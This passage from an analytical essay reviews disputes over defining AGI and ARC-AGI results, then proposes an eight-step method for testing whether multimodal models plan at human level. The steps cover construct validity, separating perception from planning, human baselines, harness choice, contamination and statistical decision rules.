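Many people in the industry complain that critics redefine AGI whenever a model comes close. Musser confirms that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, from chess to chatbots. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus in particular of helping write *A Definition of AGI*, whose standard is a well-educated adult, and then shifting the debate to ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence.

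The accusation is partly fair. Marcus answered Huang with a harder standard than the one he had signed, and scoring Astra on the easier one would have been a more direct reply. But he and Brundage had published the tasks in December 2024, ten months before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, so he didn't invent them in response to Astra. They also described success on the tasks as strong evidence of generality, not as a requirement for it.

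Supporters of AGI claims have also changed their standards. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but Kahn cites a report that the company's 2023 contract with Microsoft defined it as technology that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. By 2026, Brockman was referring to most people's threshold for AGI. Musser observes that the leading AI companies are now trying to remove the boundary that researchers used to keep moving.

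ARC Prize answers the charge differently. It says its benchmarks measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, so each new version has to test what the models still can't do. This is reasonable, because ARC Prize can replace a test without changing its definition of AGI.

The results from successive versions fit this account, but they don't prove it. Vahdati and colleagues report that in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0 percent on the first version of ARC-AGI. Scores fell to 68.8 percent on the second, and the best system scored about 13 percent on a preview of the third. Vahdati and colleagues take the drops as a sign of fundamental limits in how models combine what they know. But a benchmark built from tasks that models fail will produce low scores, whatever the reason for the failures. The second version was also harder for people. The average test-taker solved 60 percent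 of it, while average online workers solved 77 percent of the first version's public test tasks.

A drawback of the idea of a residual gap is that benchmarks can refute a claim of AGI but never confirm one, because even a perfect score doesn't count as proof. Chollet proposed a solution in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived once nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This gives the critics a fixed standard, even though the tests keep changing.

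By that standard the gap has been shrinking. The first ARC-AGI took about five years to beat and the third about six months, although developers now also work much harder on such benchmarks. But the gap had not closed by late 2026, when GPT-6 Astra still made many errors on the simple images of HumanSightBench.

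## How to test the claim

No test described so far can settle the 2023 claim. *EgoPlan-Bench* has no human score, the written problems don't test vision, and ARC-AGI-3 gives models every scene as numbers. Researchers already have the methods for a better test. It would take eight steps, each of which prevents a particular error.

### Step 1: Check that the score measures planning

Psychologists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning evidence that its score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. A planning test whose scores mostly reflect visual perception has low construct validity, however carefully it is scored.

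AI researchers often don't provide this evidence. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024:

- 78.2 percent defined the ability they were testing, but for nearly half of these (47.8 percent) there is no agreed definition.
- 53.4 percent gave evidence of construct validity.
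- 32.4 percent compared models with a human baseline.
- 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The review left out benchmarks that require video and those that companies release themselves. Tests in which a model has to act have similar problems. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular ones. In seven, a model could pass without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. Seven had flaws in how they judged success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined five set-ups of such benchmarks and found that none included a suitable measure of whether its grading was valid.

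One way to check construct validity is to compare many models and see whether tests of the same ability agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) did this for existing benchmarks with 53 models. Benchmarks of "reasoning" and "knowledge" ranked the models so similarly that the two abilities couldn't be told apart. A shared scoring format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did.

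A planning test should use several formats, and the examiner should also give the models tests of vision and knowledge in the same formats. The examiner should account for general ability separately, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores can be proxies for model size.

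Suppose scores on a written and a visual planning test correlate at 0.8, and each correlates at 0.85 with general ability. The correlation that remains after allowing for general ability is

(0.8 − 0.85²) / (1 − 0.85²) ≈ 0.28

With 50 unrelated models, the 95 percent interval for this figure runs from about 0 to 0.52, so the result would be very weak evidence of a separate planning ability. If each test correlated with general ability at only 0.6, the remaining correlation would be 0.69, which would be good evidence of one.

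### Step 2: Separate seeing, planning and acting

A robot that fails to set a table may have misread the scene, planned badly or dropped a plate. To find out which, the examiner can run the same tasks under four conditions. The model receives either images or an exact description of the scene, and it either controls the robot itself or gives instructions to a program that carries them out perfectly. Here are invented scores for three models that all succeed 45 percent of the time under ordinary conditions:

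| Main weakness | Images, own control | Images, perfect controller | Description, own control | Description, perfect controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 45% | 48% | 90% | 95% |
| Acting | 45% | 90% | 48% | 95% |
| Planning | 45% | 48% | 48% | 50% |

The last column shows how well each model plans when seeing and acting can't go wrong. If errors in seeing, planning and acting are independent, the ordinary score should equal the product of the two middle scores divided by the last one. For a model with 60 percent in both middle columns and 95 percent in the last, that gives 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.95, or 38 percent. An ordinary score of 45 percent would mean that errors in seeing and acting tend to occur on the same tasks.

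*SCOPER* (Wei, Fang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this design. In its 870 simulated household tasks, every model gives instructions to the same controller, which makes only the mistakes that the researchers insert. The model sees only images and is never told whether an action worked. A task might be to turn off any running taps, so the model has to find out whether any are running. GPT-6 Astra completed 42.1 percent of the tasks, and people using the same interface completed 95.4 percent.

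This gap probably arose mainly because Astra had trouble deciding where to look, what remained to be done and when to stop. Clumsy movement can't explain it, and neither can misreading what was in view, since telling Astra the true state of every visible object raised its score by only 2.1 points. Telling it whether its last action had worked added 6.8. In 30 percent of its failed runs, Astra stopped before finishing, and in the rest it ran out of actions. Decisions about where to look, what to do next and when to stop are part of planning, so this is the most direct evidence that a leading model in autumn 2026 planned household tasks much worse than people. GPT-6.2 Astra came out a month later and may do better.

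Other studies have varied one condition on smaller or older models. *Learning Visual Spatial Planning from Symbolic State via Modality-Gap-Aware Self-Distillation* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the small model Qwen3-VL-8B on three kinds of route and object puzzles. The model solved 17.2 percent from images and 43.1 percent from an exact description, so it had trouble with both seeing and planning. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) varied how much of the movement models had to specify. When they had to specify every movement in pick-and-place tasks, the best model succeeded 38.3 percent of the time. With ready-made navigation commands, commercial models generally exceeded 50 percent on similar tasks.

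The description has to come from the simulator's records. When Wei and colleagues replaced the images with written captions, Astra's success rate fell to 14.1 percent. The description should also include irrelevant facts, because mentioning only the running tap would give away what the model should do. It should cover only what the model could have seen by that point, or the model will not need to look around.

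A perfect controller never fails, so it can't test whether the model notices a failed action. Wei and colleagues therefore made two versions of each of 180 tasks, one of which included a failure such as a slipping grip. Astra completed 72.8 percent of the versions without a failure and 59.6 percent of those with one. The test proposed here should give the model images and use the same kind of controller, which is reliable except for planned failures. This condition should decide whether a model has reached human level, since the claim is about multimodal models and planning doesn't include dexterity. The other three conditions help explain the result.

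### Step 3: Choose tasks and ways to score them

A test with only one type of task would measure a speciality. This one should have at least four:

- Household tasks in simulated homes.
- Problems from domains invented for the test, with written rules and a picture of the starting situation.
- Games without instructions, shown as pictures.
- Open-ended plans, such as a dinner for eight or a week's work for a team of volunteers.

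The examiner should define the range of tasks before writing any, then sample from it at random. Otherwise the tasks may not represent that range. In an example from Bean and colleagues, a mathematics exam bans calculators, so its problems use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, and scores on them don't predict how a model handles larger numbers.

The tasks within each type also have to differ from one another. *ARC-AGI-3* compared games by writing programs to solve them. It considered two games too similar if one program that solved both was less than half the combined length of two programs that each solved one.

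Before testing a model, the examiner should run three simple programs on the test. The first has full information about the simulator and tries to solve each task through the same controls as the model. If it succeeds, the task is possible. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 4.7 percent of the failures it recorded came from broken tasks, some of which depended on search engines that no longer worked. The second program does nothing and the third acts at random, so both should fail. Zhu and colleagues found that a program returning empty answers scored 38 percent on a test of airline customer service, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as success.

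For the first three types of task, a program should check only the final state, because comparing the model's actions with a reference plan would penalise good alternatives. For the open-ended plans, experts should compare a model's plan with a person's without knowing which is which. An editor should first put both in the same layout, because headings or phrasing could reveal which plan is the model's. Some pairs should contain a plan with a deliberate serious flaw, such as a dish with eggs for a guest who is allergic to them. If experts miss these flaws, their judgments can't show that two plans are equally good.

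Language models would cost less than expert graders, but they cannot yet reliably replace them. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage data analysis, three language models agreed only moderately with experts who graded blind.

### Step 4: Specify the people

A random sample of adults is a reasonable comparison group for household tasks and games. For open-ended plans, the comparison group could be people who make such plans for a living. Researchers should assign tasks at random, because volunteers who pick their own will choose those they are good at.

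People and models should get the same instructions, images, controller, practice tasks and number of actions. Both should be able to take notes, and a model that can run programs should compete with people who have a computer. People should earn a bonus for success, and the time limit should be long enough that extra time helps them little in a trial run. Even publishing the time limit would be unusual, as the audit in *HumanVQA* showed.

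Wei and colleagues met several of these conditions. Ten people who hadn't helped to design the tasks attempted them with the same interface and limits as the models. They failed 78 of 1,740 attempts, none because of an unclear instruction. But ten people are too few to represent adults in general, however many tasks they do.

The examiner should also use the same statistic for people and models, so that a model's best result isn't compared with people's average, or the reverse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks anyone who uses different statistics to justify the choice.

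### Step 5: Fix the harness in advance

*Harness-Bench* (2026) reports that changing only the harness moved nine models' scores by 5.0 to 9.5 points and a tenth model's by 39.2. On tasks with images, the model Kimi scored 28.1 in one harness and 72.7 in another. The choice of model usually matters more. Across the many benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the differences between models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the differences between harnesses. But a typical harness effect is still larger than the five-point margin in the decision rule below, so it could change the verdict.

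An examiner who tries several harnesses and reports only the best result will overstate what the model can do. The harness should be public before the test starts, and its makers should adjust it only on separate practice tasks. The report should give two scores, one from a minimal harness that passes on images, keeps the conversation and carries out the model's instructions, and one from the fuller harness. Given the dispute over ARC-AGI-3, both harnesses should keep the model's reasoning between moves, since people remember their own reasoning.

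The gap between the two scores also suggests how much a model relies on the harness. A fuller harness from Wei and colleagues, which keeps a record of evidence and runs a check after each action, raised Astra's score by 4.8 points and the scores of four weaker models by 18.8 to 22.5 points. The weaker models evidently relied more on the harness to keep track of the task.

Some models can write their own harness. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) tested this on ARC-AGI-3, and scores ranged from zero to nearly perfect. Software that a model writes during the test should count as the model's own work, because people may write programs too. But the examiner should limit the total computation. Kim and Kim point out that a system can reach the right answer after a failure either by revising the wrong idea or by generating new attempts until one succeeds. With an unlimited budget, the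 score alone doesn't distinguish the two.

### Step 6: Keep the tasks private and unlike the public ones

The simplest form of contamination is training on the exact test questions. A developer can also train a model on similar tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains how to produce millions of them. A model invents tasks like the published examples and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model then trains on the reasoning behind the correct ones.

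Private tasks don't help much if they closely resemble the public ones. SCOPER has separate practice and test tasks, but both come from the same templates, so its results show how well models handle new cases of known kinds. The examiner should publish only enough examples to explain the format, and should have other designers create most of the private tasks.

The examiner can measure the effect of targeted training by including a few private tasks that resemble the public ones and comparing scores on these with scores on unfamiliar tasks. Suppose people score 80 percent on both kinds, while a model scores 88 percent on the familiar tasks and 62 percent on the unfamiliar ones. Since people do equally well on both, the model's 26-point drop suggests that it has practised for this test. Only the unfamiliar tasks should count towards the verdict. In the domains with written rules, the examiner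 can also rename objects and actions to find out whether the model relies on familiar words.

The test files should contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers filter the files out of their training data. If a model can complete the string, it was probably trained on the files. Examiners should use each set of private tasks for only one round, because a company that runs its model on its own computers receives every task they send.

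### Step 7: Set the decision rule

Suppose people succeed in 80 percent of 200 attempts and a model in 78 percent of 200. It is tempting to call this a tie. The 95 percent interval for the difference is

−0.02 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.78 × 0.22 / 200) ≈ −0.02 ± 0.08

or from about −10 to +6 points. The model could be ten points worse than people, so the test has not shown that the two are equal to within five points. With 2,000 attempts each, the interval would run from −4.5 to +0.5 points, and it would have shown this.

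"No significant difference" is therefore a poor standard for human level, because the easiest way to meet it is to run a small test. A better rule sets a margin in advance, here five points:

- If the whole interval lies above −5, the model has reached human level on average. It may also be better than people.
- If the whole interval lies below −5, it has not.
- If the interval includes −5, the result is open.

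With 2,000 attempts each, a model that succeeded 70 percent of the time would have an interval from −12.7 to −7.3 and would clearly fall short.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts at similar tasks tend to succeed or fail together. If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group correlate at r, the number of attempts is effectively smaller by a factor of

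1 + (m − 1) × r

With groups of four and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so 2,000 attempts give as much information as 1,250 independent ones. The interval widens to about −5.2 to +1.2, so the result is inconclusive. To compensate, the examiner needs 3,200 attempts each, in 800 groups. A model exactly as good as people would then pass about 98 percent of the time, but one that was really two points worse would pass about 64 percent of the time.

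Groups of four also let the examiner test consistency. A model can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts, but a person can't, so the examiner can write four close variants of each task, as *Humanity's First Exam* does, and give all four to the same person. Consistency is the share of groups in which all four attempts succeed, measured for both people and the model. A margin of ten points is more realistic here because there are only 800 groups.

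A good average can also hide a type of task that a model can hardly do, as it did for Kimi K3 on Plan-Bench (2026). The interval for each type should therefore lie above −10 too. For the open-ended plans, the interval for the model's win rate in blind comparisons should lie above 45 percent. Winning exactly half of 400 independent comparisons is just enough, because the interval then runs from 45.1 to 54.9 percent.

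### Step 8: Write down in advance what each result would mean

The examiner should publish the rule before testing any model, along with what each result would mean for the four parts of the claim. Otherwise, both supporters and critics can reinterpret the results afterwards.

Testing the last part of the claim, that human-level planning is evidence of progress toward general intelligence, requires two more experiments. In one, researchers give the test to narrow systems, such as a conventional planner with exact descriptions and a small model trained specifically on household videos. If these systems pass, a general model's passing is weak evidence of generality.

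The other experiment uses two copies of an open model. Researchers train one copy on planning and the other on the same amount of different material. They then test both on tasks that neither kind of training covered, such as interpreting charts or learning the grammar of an invented language. If better planning contributes to general intelligence, the copy trained on planning should improve more on these tasks.

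| Part of the claim | Result that confirms it | Result that refutes it | Result that leaves it open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning is a distinct, measurable ability | After allowing for general ability, planning tests in different formats agree with each other more than with tests of other abilities | They agree no more with each other than with other tests | Too few models to tell |
| "Human-level" has a definite meaning | Two separate samples of people score within 5 points of each other, and experts agree on which plans are good | The samples differ by more than 5 points, or experts often disagree | The interval for the difference includes 5 points |
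| Multimodal models can reach it | At least one model meets every condition in step 7 | No single test can refute this | Every model falls short or has an open result |
| Reaching it is evidence of progress toward general intelligence | Narrow systems fail, and training on planning improves other work | Narrow systems pass, and training on planning improves nothing else | The two experiments point in different directions |

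The third row is uneven because a failure shows only that one model in one harness fell short of the people in the sample. If the second part fails, the third has no definite meaning either, and the examiner should report the scores without calling any of them human-level.

### What it would cost and what it would leave out

At the roughly $13 per game that ARC Prize paid its players, 3,200 human attempts would cost about $42,000, and a second sample of people would double that. The same number of model attempts would cost $16,000 at the $5 per attempt of Toropov's robot test, but about $1.1 million at the $340 per game of Astra's most expensive ARC-AGI-3 run. The three conditions needed only to explain the result could use a few hundred attempts each.

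Writing the tasks might be the largest expense. The test needs 800 groups that really differ. By comparison, ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, and SCOPER's 870 tasks come from 35 templates. The check in step 1 also requires around 50 models, though it can use a cheaper selection of tasks.

Some uncertainty would remain even with an unlimited budget. Companies don't publish their training data, so an examiner can make tasks that are probably new to a model but can't prove that they are. The five-point margin reflects a judgement about which differences matter, and a hospital might want a stricter margin. Results from simulated homes may not carry over to real ones, where objects break and people interrupt.

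The test would also leave out the longest plans. It could include plans for a dinner or a week of volunteering, but not for the six-month projects that Cotra considers hard to divide into parts. Experts could compare two written plans for such a project, but they couldn't see how well either would work in the project's fourth month.
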